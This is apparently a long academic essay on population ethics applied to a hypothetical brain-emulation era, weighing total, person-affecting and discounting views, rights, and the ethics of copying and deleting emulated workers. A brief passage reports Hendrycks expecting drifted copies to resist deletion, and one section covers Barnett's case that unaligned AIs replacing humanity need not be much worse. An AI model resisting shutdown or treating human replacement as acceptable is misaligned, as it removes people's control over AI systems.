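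The theory does not determine K. Tarsney and Thomas show that variable-value views also approach a critical-level view when the background population is large enough, but how large it has to be depends on how quickly extra lives lose value. Variable-value views discount extra lives of every kind, whereas MacAskill's saturation view reduces the value of similar experiences.

Egalitarian theories mostly behave the same way. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many of them approach prioritarianism, which adds up welfare after giving more weight to people who are badly off. That weighting could favour emulations if they were worse off than later people. But even if their welfare counted a hundred times as much, the safety policy would need to raise the chance of survival by only 5 × 10^−17 to match the reform.

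An exception is geometric rank-discounting. It puts everyone in order from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks by a constant proportion at every step:

V = β w₁ + β² w₂ + β³ w₃ + …

where β is slightly less than 1. Suppose β falls short of 1 by one part in a trillion and there is no background population. The benchmark's emulations, being worse off than later people, take 99.995 percent of the available weight. Even raising the chance of the later future from 50 percent to 100 percent would then be worth less than a two-thousandth as much as the reform.

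This removes the later future's dominance, but it also implies that, with a large background population, adding one excellent life just below the best existing one can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas say this implication "seems crazy" to them, and it is a strong reason not to rely on the theory.

Mogensen mentions another possible exception, the view that outcomes with different numbers of people cannot be compared. On that view, survival is neither better nor worse than extinction. But a million blissful lives would also be no better than a million and one lives of pure suffering, which makes the view very hard to believe.

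### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Hyde quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's summary: "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If existing can't be better for a person than never existing, then creating someone with a good life benefits nobody.

Suppose a government makes the choice before the era begins, when about eight billion humans exist and no emulations do. The later future's 10^30 new lives add no value. Improving later lives usually adds none either, because almost any large change to history changes who is born, so the better future would contain different people from the worse one. Extinction would still be very bad for the eight billion. If they would otherwise live another 40 years on average, they would lose about 3 × 10^9 life-equivalents.

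The emulation era loses its value for the same reason. The reform would help emulations that don't exist yet, and it would probably affect which ones come to exist. After the era starts, existing emulations count, but if every spur is a new person, most of the workforce has just come into existence and will soon end. A typical one-hour spur runs for 3.6 seconds of real time, so a change to working conditions that took even a minute to debate would help almost none of the spurs alive when the debate began.

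John Broome has argued that this neutrality about new people leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone could be born with a good life, born with a better one, or not born. If adding either life makes the world neither better nor worse, then both outcomes seem exactly as good as the one without that person. But then they are as good as each other, although one is better for the person.

Hyde objects that this begs the question by assuming that the welfare of hypothetical people matters. But the person exists whether they get the good life or the better one, so a person-affecting view can say that the better life is better for them. A more promising reply is that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "equally good", because the outcomes with and without the person might be impossible to rank precisely.

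That reply has an awkward result, which Mogensen calls "greedy neutrality". If adding people makes outcomes hard to rank, it can cancel a definite improvement. A reform that ended torture but also changed the number of happy people might then be neither better nor worse overall. In an emulation era, almost any policy would change how many copies employers make, so most policies could not be ranked.

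### Scanned people in the later future

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that person-affecting views could give the far future substantial weight if some people alive now might survive into it. The long-term effects of present choices could then make up most of what is at stake for those people. Otherwise, these views seem to give the later future little weight, because nobody alive now will be there.

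Stopping ageing would not by itself make the far future matter overwhelmingly more than the near future. Gustafsson and Kosonen use the annual risk of death for an American aged 30, about 0.13 percent. At that risk, a person who didn't age would live about 770 years on average. If a treatment that stops ageing has more than an 8 percent chance of working in time, more than half of a typical person's expected future life comes after the next century. For the expected life after the next century to be 10,000 times as long as the expected life within it, the annual risk would have to fall below one in a million.

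Brain emulation could go much further, provided an emulation is conscious and preserves what matters in survival. Many philosophers think what matters is psychological continuity, a chain of memories and other mental links. It can hold between a person and an emulation even if they are not strictly the same person. Others think what matters is an unbroken stream of consciousness, which might survive if engineers replaced the brain gradually.

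A single emulation that runs for billions of years may still not be enough, because it will slowly forget. Suppose it keeps a fraction r of its psychology each year, and its welfare in year t matters to the original person in proportion to r^t. With a constant welfare of u per year, an endless emulation is worth

u(r + r² + r³ + …) = ur/(1 − r)

If it loses 1 percent of its psychology a year, this is only 99 years' worth of welfare. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that it would have to keep at least 99.9999 percent each year for the later part to outweigh the first century 10,000 times over.

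Copying removes this limit. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare three prospects for somebody who is about to become an emulation, with every year equally good:

| Prospect | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | none |
| A+ | 4 years | 1 year |
| B | 3 years | 3 years |

A+ seems at least as good for the original person as A, because it contains everything in A plus another good year. B seems better than A+, because it trades one year of one copy for two years of the other. B should therefore be better than A, and the welfare of copies should add up. This argument applies the mere addition argument to one person's future.

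In the benchmark, this gives each of the thousand originals about 10^10 life-equivalents, before allowing for forgetting. A copy that lives 50 subjective years and loses 1 percent of its psychology each year counts for about 39 years. Each new copy started from the original scan begins with all its links to the scanned person intact. So if the government chooses before the scans are made, the calculation again includes most of the era's welfare, but almost all of that welfare belongs to a thousand people.

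The later future can regain its dominance too. Suppose one in ten billion of its lives belongs to copies of people alive before the era, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that copies preserve what matters to those people. The expected stake is

10^30 × 10^−10 × 10^−6 = 10^14

life-equivalents, about 30,000 times as much as existing people could expect from the rest of their ordinary lives. The number would be lower if the copies had forgotten most of their originals' psychology, but it has a lot of room to fall.

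The argument depends heavily on adding up the value of the copies' lives. The alternative is to treat copying as a lottery in which the original has an equal chance of becoming each copy. Two copies that each live three years are then worth only three years of life, and a billion copies are worth no more than one average copy. Gustafsson and Kosonen object that adding a bad life can then be better than adding good ones. If the first copy has a welfare of 13, adding two copies with a welfare of 1 each lowers the average to 5, while adding one copy with a welfare of −1 lowers it only to 6.

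That is a serious objection to averaging, but it doesn't show that full addition is right. Someone who rejects the first step of the mere addition argument for populations could also reject it here. Kent's reaction to the offer of an extra year that would run several times also suggests that people don't value extra copies of themselves in proportion to their number. Still, even a small chance that addition is correct may keep the stakes large.

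Prudential Longtermism also has different practical implications from the total view. Speed matters more, as it does in Bostrom's calculations for existing people. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that their view supports faster research into life extension and more willingness to accept existential risk from AI.

### Counting only bad lives

Many people who think that creating a happy person is neutral also think that creating a miserable one is bad, a pair of views known as the asymmetry. In a simple version, new lives worth living add nothing to V, while each new life with welfare below zero lowers V by the amount of its suffering.

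The later future still has the larger effect because it contains more lives. If one life in a million has a welfare of −1, the benchmark era contributes −10^7 and the later future −10^24. Mogensen illustrates the scale with infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, even his modest future of 10^16 people would include more than 30 billion children with the disease.

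If adding happy people is simply neutral, a later future is at best neutral, and a large one will almost certainly contain some terrible lives. The safety policy then looks harmful, because it makes those lives more likely and the good lives cannot compensate for them. Greedy neutrality might avoid that conclusion, because it implies that futures with different numbers of happy people cannot be ranked. A policy that makes later lives less likely to be terrible, without changing how many people exist, avoids this dispute and could be worth far more than any reform of the emulation era.

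### Discounting welfare by date

All the theories so far could treat a life in the year 3000 in the same way as one today. Pure time preference gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. At one percent a year, welfare t years from now is worth 1/1.01^t as much as welfare now. The later future's advantage of 10^17 disappears when

1.01^t = 10^17

which happens after about 3,900 years. If all 10^30 later lives took place at that distance, they would count for no more than the emulation era.

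Lives that come sooner would keep more weight. Suppose the 10^30 lives come at a steady rate over 2.5 billion years, or 4 × 10^20 a year. If that civilisation reached full size immediately after the era, its discounted total would be about 100 years' worth, or 4 × 10^22 lives, which is four billion times the benchmark. The discount would remove this advantage only if the civilisation started about 2,200 years later. Even if the era's successors only kept its hardware running, they would produce 100 times the era's discounted total.

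Higher discount rates have a larger effect. The LessWrong post *Rationalists don’t care about the future* considers a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light and discounts at about 7 percent a year. The number of stars it reaches grows roughly with the square of time, but the discount grows exponentially and eventually outweighs this growth. The post puts only 3.3 percent of the value after the first ten years, but by its own formula that is the share within the first ten years. Its main point still holds over a longer period, since about 99 percent of the value comes within 120 years.

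The post takes its discount rate from returns on investment, but Ord objects to applying discount rates for money to welfare. One commenter says a benefit in a hundred years seems less valuable mainly because they might not be there to receive it. Uncertainty is a good reason to reduce an expected benefit, but Tarsney's model already includes it, so adding a pure time preference for the same reason would count the uncertainty twice.

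A better argument for discounting is that treating all generations equally seems to ask too much of people. Mogensen quotes the economist Frank Ramsey, who found in 1928 that equal treatment would require people to save far more than anyone would normally suggest. But this objection is about people's duties, and it could support limiting them without making later welfare less valuable.

Philosophers including Sidgwick, Rawls and Parfit have rejected pure time preference, as Ramsey did. At a discount rate of one percent a year, for example, a person living around 1900 BC should have counted the lives of all eight billion people alive today as worth about four minutes of one life in their own time. Nothing about living in the Bronze Age could justify that. MacAskill, as quoted by Hyde, says that "distance in time is like distance in space", and few people think somebody's suffering matters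 less because it happens further away.

With emulations, the discount would also depend on whose clock is used. If an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed discounted by one percent per subjective year, welfare one calendar year away would count for about 1/20,000 as much as welfare now. A delay of less than four calendar years would cancel the later future's 10^17-fold advantage. A biological human using the same rate would value welfare after that delay almost in full, and under the theory neither would have a reason to adopt the other's clock.

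Discounting does not avoid the repugnant conclusion either, although the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists it among the possible responses. Discounting reduces the value of a large population only if that population lives later. Emulations could all live in the same year as the smaller, happier population, and the same discount would then apply to both.

### Which theories remove the later future's dominance

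The table compares the two periods in the example, with 10^13 emulated lives at 1 and 10^30 later lives at 2. The middle column assumes the later future is certain to happen.

| Theory | Does improving later lives outweigh improving emulated ones? | Can a tiny rise in the chance of a later future outweigh the reform? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Yes |
| Average view, no background population | Yes | No, it takes about five percentage points |
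| Average view, very large background | Yes | Yes, if later welfare is above the background average |
| Critical-level view | Yes | Yes, if later welfare is above the critical level |
| Variable-value view | Yes | Only if extra lives lose value slowly or the background is very large |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric rank-discounting | No, if later people are better off | No |
| Different-sized populations can't be compared | Yes, if numbers stay the same | No ranking |
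| Person-affecting view, nobody survives as a copy | Neither counts before the era | Only for the sake of people already alive |
| Person-affecting view, copies add up | Yes, if enough later lives are copies of existing people | Yes, on the same condition |
| Simple asymmetry | Yes, for lives below zero | No, a later future is at best neutral |
| Time preference of 1% a year | Only if large populations come soon enough | Only if large populations come soon enough |

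## Whether later numbers can justify harm during the transition

According to Econlib, Bryan Caplan asked Hanson in June 2016 to rate the emulation era from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise), with and without human extinction at its end. Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the entire future. He gave 5 to a future that reaches the emulation stage, 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year later, and 2 to one in which humans never develop AI.

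Caplan replied on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that "an infinite population of ems" would not mitigate it. Hanson rejected the charge of indifference, writing that if the future as a whole is hugely valuable, a fall in its value from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm.

If the scale is proportional to total welfare and the three points between 2 and 5 stand for 10^30 good lives, then 0.1 stands for about 3 × 10^28 lives. Killing everyone now alive would remove only about 3 × 10^9 life-equivalents, one part in 10^19 of that, so Hanson's 0.1 would be far too large to represent only those deaths. He may expect a civilisation without biological humans to do slightly worse later, or he may have picked a small round number. A strict total utilitarian who expected the later future to go equally well would have had to answer 5.0, so Caplan's complaint is stronger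 against the total view than against Hanson.

Part of the dispute is factual. In a summary of his objections on Econlib, Caplan asks why mere simulations would be conscious. If they aren't, his objection holds under the total view too, because even an infinite number of them would be worth nothing. One reader suggested a case that tests how much biology matters, in which everybody wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged, with robot bodies available at almost no cost. Biological humanity has ended in this case, but nobody has died if emulation preserves what matters in survival.

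Someone can believe that emulations matter as much as humans do and still deny that creating them makes up for killing eight billion people. Hanson was therefore unfair to say that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who think nothing matters unless it contains a lot of oxygen atoms.

The danger would be significant on Caplan's figures. *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to his review, quotes him as saying that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 percent. That yearly figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, with 25 subjective years to a generation, would go through 40 generations a year, and the chance would be 18 percent. Hanson answers that he offered human survival as a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

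### One person's loss and another's gain

Someone who puts up with an hour of dentistry to avoid years of toothache gets the benefit herself. An emulation who spends a subjective century in forced labour gets nothing from good lives lived a million years later, however many there are. The philosopher John Rawls objected, as T. R. Edward puts it, that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. It treats a loss to one person and a gain to another as if both fell within a single life.

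Robert Nozick drew a similar conclusion from the same fact. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains his reasoning by comparing people with tools. A hammer exists to help somebody do something, but a person has her own life to live, and it is the only one she has. Using her for someone else's benefit ignores this.

John Taurek went further, and *Deontological Side Constraints* quotes his refusal to take seriously any notion of the sum of two people's separate losses. If losses to different people don't add up, the total view's V doesn't measure anything that matters, and 10^30 later lives carry no more weight than one. But then killing a trillion emulations would be no worse than killing one, which is very hard to accept.

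A less extreme approach compares people one at a time and gives priority to whoever has the most at stake. Forced safety work would deprive each emulation of most of the value of a life. The policy might give each possible later person a slightly higher chance of existing, and on a person-affecting view even that is no benefit. No later individual has as much at stake as the worker. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* makes a similar point about Shulman and Bostrom, who count cheap copying as one way for digital minds to have stronger claims than humans, when copying increases the number of claims without making any of them larger. The later future's advantage over the emulation era comes almost entirely from numbers, so this approach would remove most of it.

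R. M. Hare thought the objection misunderstood utilitarianism. In a passage quoted in *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005), he says that equal concern for everyone means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, as utilitarians do. Hare is right that utilitarians don't overlook anybody, but the objection is that someone can still be sacrificed after their interests have been fully counted.

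The separateness of persons doesn't determine what should replace the total. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* notes that Rawls and Nozick both start from it but arrive at very different kinds of liberalism. Rawls would judge the basic institutions of an emulation society largely by how its worst-off members fared. Nozick would forbid forced labour but could allow a miserable contract that a worker freely signed. Edward also finds a tension in Rawls's method, because the objection relies on cases with only a few people, while Rawls elsewhere says to judge principles of justice by their effects on society as a whole.

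### Rights and very large stakes

Nozick treats rights as side-constraints, not as goods to maximise. A constraint against kidnapping would forbid a government from kidnapping one innocent person even if doing so would prevent a thousand other kidnappings.

A constraint of this kind is compatible with the total view's ranking. Suppose a solar storm is about to destroy two data centres, and engineers can shield only one. One runs a million emulations with good lives ahead of them, and the other holds the only working design for spacecraft that could carry civilisation to other stars. Someone who accepts the ranking but believes in rights could shield the spacecraft design, because the storm would kill the emulations and nobody would be using them. The same person could refuse to force those emulations to design the spacecraft. Taurek objects to the ranking itself, so his objection would apply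 even in the storm case.

Moderate deontologists let sufficiently high stakes override rights, so the size of the later future is a problem for them. In the earlier example, forced safety work raised the chance of a later future with 10^16 lives by 0.4 percentage points, an expected gain of four lives for every life-equivalent spent in forced labour. A constraint that can be overridden only when the gain is a million lives for each one harmed would forbid this policy.

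If the later future holds 10^30 lives, the same 0.4 percentage points are worth an expected 4 × 10^14 lives for each one harmed, and the constraint no longer forbids the harm. It would permit forced labour even if that labour raised the chance of that future by only one in a hundred billion. A right that can be overridden at any fixed ratio therefore protects nobody in the era from a government that believes the future population will be large enough.

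Defenders of rights could make the constraint absolute, or require near certainty before anyone may override it. They could also count only the harm a violation prevents, not the happy lives it creates. Under that rule, forced labour could still be permissible to stop an enormous amount of torture, but not merely to populate other galaxies.

### Replacing people with happier ones

On the total view, it can also be right to kill people simply to reuse their resources. Hardware that runs one emulation could run another instead. If the second would be one percent happier and nothing is lost in the switch, V is higher when the operator deletes the first emulation and starts the second. If a slightly happier model came out every subjective week, the operator ought to switch every week, and no emulation would live longer than a week.

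The case for diverting resources from biological humans would be even stronger. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They say that on a simple utilitarian view, if everyone complied, humans ought to hand over all their resources and die once they were no longer useful.

For a utilitarian, the fear, grief and ruined plans that killing causes count against replacing people, but a painless and secret replacement would avoid most of these harms, and a gain of 10^30 lives would outweigh the rest. Like the total view, any theory that judges acts only by their outcomes and counts the welfare of new people can favour replacement in some cases.

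Shulman and Bostrom mention that dying young may be a serious deprivation for a mind that could have lived for centuries, and unfair if others do live that long. A theory that counted this when ranking outcomes would give a reason to keep existing minds running rather than replace them quickly, though a large enough gain in numbers could still outweigh it.

### Barnett on human and AI successors

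In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett applies this impartiality to AI systems that do not share human preferences. AIs that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that did so would probably leave none behind. If those AIs had welfare, their lives would count as much as human ones, and a total utilitarian would have no clear reason to prefer human successors.

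Barnett gives several reasons to think such AIs might have welfare. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore arise fairly easily in complex minds. AIs that learn from human writing would probably pick up many human concepts of value. Humans are also not especially devoted to the total view. They breed animals mainly to eat them, and they protect wilderness that could hold data centres full of happy minds.

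Critics reply that most of the value in a large future could come from a minority who deliberately create good lives. Suppose there are a million possible systems of values, exactly one of which has this aim. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including that one, and divides its resources equally among them, so a thousandth goes to creating good lives. If an AI civilisation held a random thousand, the expected share would be only a millionth. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why someone might prefer humans without valuing species membership itself. Barnett doubts that AIs' values would be anything like random. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it is as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to children, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

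This disagreement matters less for emulations, because they would start with human minds and values. But they would be copied from only about a thousand people, chosen for their productivity, and those people might not include the minority whose values mattered most.

Barnett still thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die, but he does not think it would be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades. He suspects that those who disagree value the species itself in addition to its members, a view he calls "human species preservationism". That view would justify delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, even if billions of people died as a result. Bostrom's argument for safety over speed would also justify such a delay, but only if humanity's successors would be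 worse or there would be none.

### Partiality

Some people openly prefer their own kind. *Why I am not a successionist* compares replacing humanity with replacing a family. The post rejects killing or sterilising relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and applies the same reasoning to humanity.

In his *Book Review*, Alexander takes a similar position about values. He concedes that people from earlier centuries would have hated the present and that his own values are "provincial and arbitrary", but asks whether he may defend them anyway. He distrusts people who say they approve in advance of whatever the future comes to value, because they usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls that readers of a science-fiction story were angry with its author for even imagining an otherwise pleasant future in which rape was legal. Hanson advises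 readers to look at the emulation era through its residents' eyes before opposing it, though he accepts that some readers may be right that opposing it is true to their values.

Partiality towards one's own kind can be a reason to refuse to be replaced, but it is a much weaker reason to harm outsiders. A parent may feed her own child first, but she may not kill the neighbours' children to get the food. And if partiality permits eight billion humans to favour their own kind, it also permits a trillion emulations to favour theirs.

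Emulations might not be outsiders, either. They would remember human childhoods and might have living human relatives. Shulman and Bostrom note that states favour their own citizens over foreigners in greater need, but that digital minds working as advisers or assistants could be closer to us socially than strangers on the other side of the world. They also warn that people have used similar claims of privilege to justify oppressing other human groups. They think minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they run on.

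### Utilitarian replies

Utilitarians have their own reasons to avoid such harm, because coercion provokes resistance and even a small risk of war can cancel the benefit. Suppose forced safety work has a 90 percent chance of raising the probability of a good later future by 0.1 percentage points, and a 10 percent chance of starting a conflict that lowers it by 1 point. The expected change is 0.09 − 0.1, a loss of 0.01 points. A government that felt sure of its plan could easily overlook this risk, so a firm rule against forced labour might do better than judging each case separately.

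Cooperation can also require giving up only a small share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99 percent of resources to the digital minds that benefit most from them and 0.01 percent to humans. They expect humans to find this at least 90 percent as good as having everything, because the total would be so large. A total utilitarian would lose one part in 10,000. With 10^30 lives at stake, that is 10^26 lives, far more than the emulation era contains. The bargain still increases the expected number of lives if it raises the chance of a peaceful outcome from 50 percent to anything above 50.005 percent.

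In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that supporters of the total view could take distant galaxies in the far future and leave nearby resources to people who care about their own communities, because the total view values good lives equally wherever and whenever they occur.

Moral uncertainty gives less dependable protection. Someone who thinks the total view is probably wrong might still follow it, because it assigns so much more value to the outcome than rival views do. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some methods of handling uncertainty lead to this result. They prefer methods that reserve some resources for existing humans, even if that is probably not the best use of them.

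These replies make it unlikely that a real government would face a clear choice between the rights of emulations and 10^30 later lives, but they don't show that the total view would give the right answer if one did. A dictator with reliable forecasts, a painless method of killing and no rivals would have little to fear from conflict, and a utilitarian would have to approve of a replacement that raised V.

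### Ending billions of spurs

One possible harm, the ending of spurs, would be routine. If all the benchmark's trillion emulations were one-hour spurs, about 280 billion would end every second. Suppose each had agreed to this before the copying, when it was still the original.

On the total view, ending a spur is neutral if the hardware immediately runs another hour of equally good life. Using spurs would be objectionable only if they suffered, or if the hardware could have supported better lives.

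In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) reaches a similar verdict from the copy's own point of view. He proposes that a rational agent should care about other minds in proportion to how much of the agent's identity they carry, with the credit for each piece of information divided among everyone who holds it. On this view, ending 999 of a thousand identical copies is like shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, because the play survives. Once copies have different experiences, ending one destroys something unique, though an hour's work is only a tiny part of what a spur remembers.

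But unlike a copy of *Hamlet* about to be shredded, a spur might become absorbed in its work, or frightened, and want to go on. Hendrycks expects that copies will have a reason to resist deletion once they have drifted far enough from the original.

How much the earlier agreement settles depends partly on whether the spur is the same person as the original. If it is, it made the promise itself. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law already holds people responsible for what they did earlier, and that related copies might share responsibilities in the same way. That could bind a spur to finish the job, or to give up any claim to the original's savings. But a patient who agreed to surgery last week may still refuse it just before the operation, and a promise to die is at least as hard to enforce.

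If the spur is a new person, it never agreed to the arrangement. The original agreed for it, kept the wages and went on living, and Nozick's point that each person has only one life would apply fully to the spur. If the spur and the original are the same person, ending the spur is closer to losing an afternoon's memories.

Under either description, the agreement is good evidence that the original didn't dread the arrangement and that most of its spurs won't either. But a billion spurs copied from one original provide weaker evidence than a billion independent people would, because their consent repeats one person's judgement, and employers chose that person partly for being willing. Alexander notes that it hardly matters whether deletion is death, because emulations who think it isn't will volunteer and outcompete the others. Bostrom and Shulman hold that digital minds capable of informed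 consent should not work without it, but that consent alone isn't reliable protection. Someone could engineer a mind to consent, or one unusually compliant person could make enough copies to form a huge exploited underclass.

The hardest cases are the spurs that change their minds about being deleted. If one in a million did so, the benchmark year would contain about nine trillion of them. Deleting them might leave V unchanged, so an objection based on rights would have to be to the act and not to the outcome. The alternative is to let them retire. At a millionth of human speed, a retired spur would need only a billionth of the processing power of a typical working emulation. It would experience very little at first, but somebody could speed it up later, when hardware was cheaper. Excluding memory storage, all nine trillion could retire on the processing power of about 9,000 of the era's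 trillion emulations.
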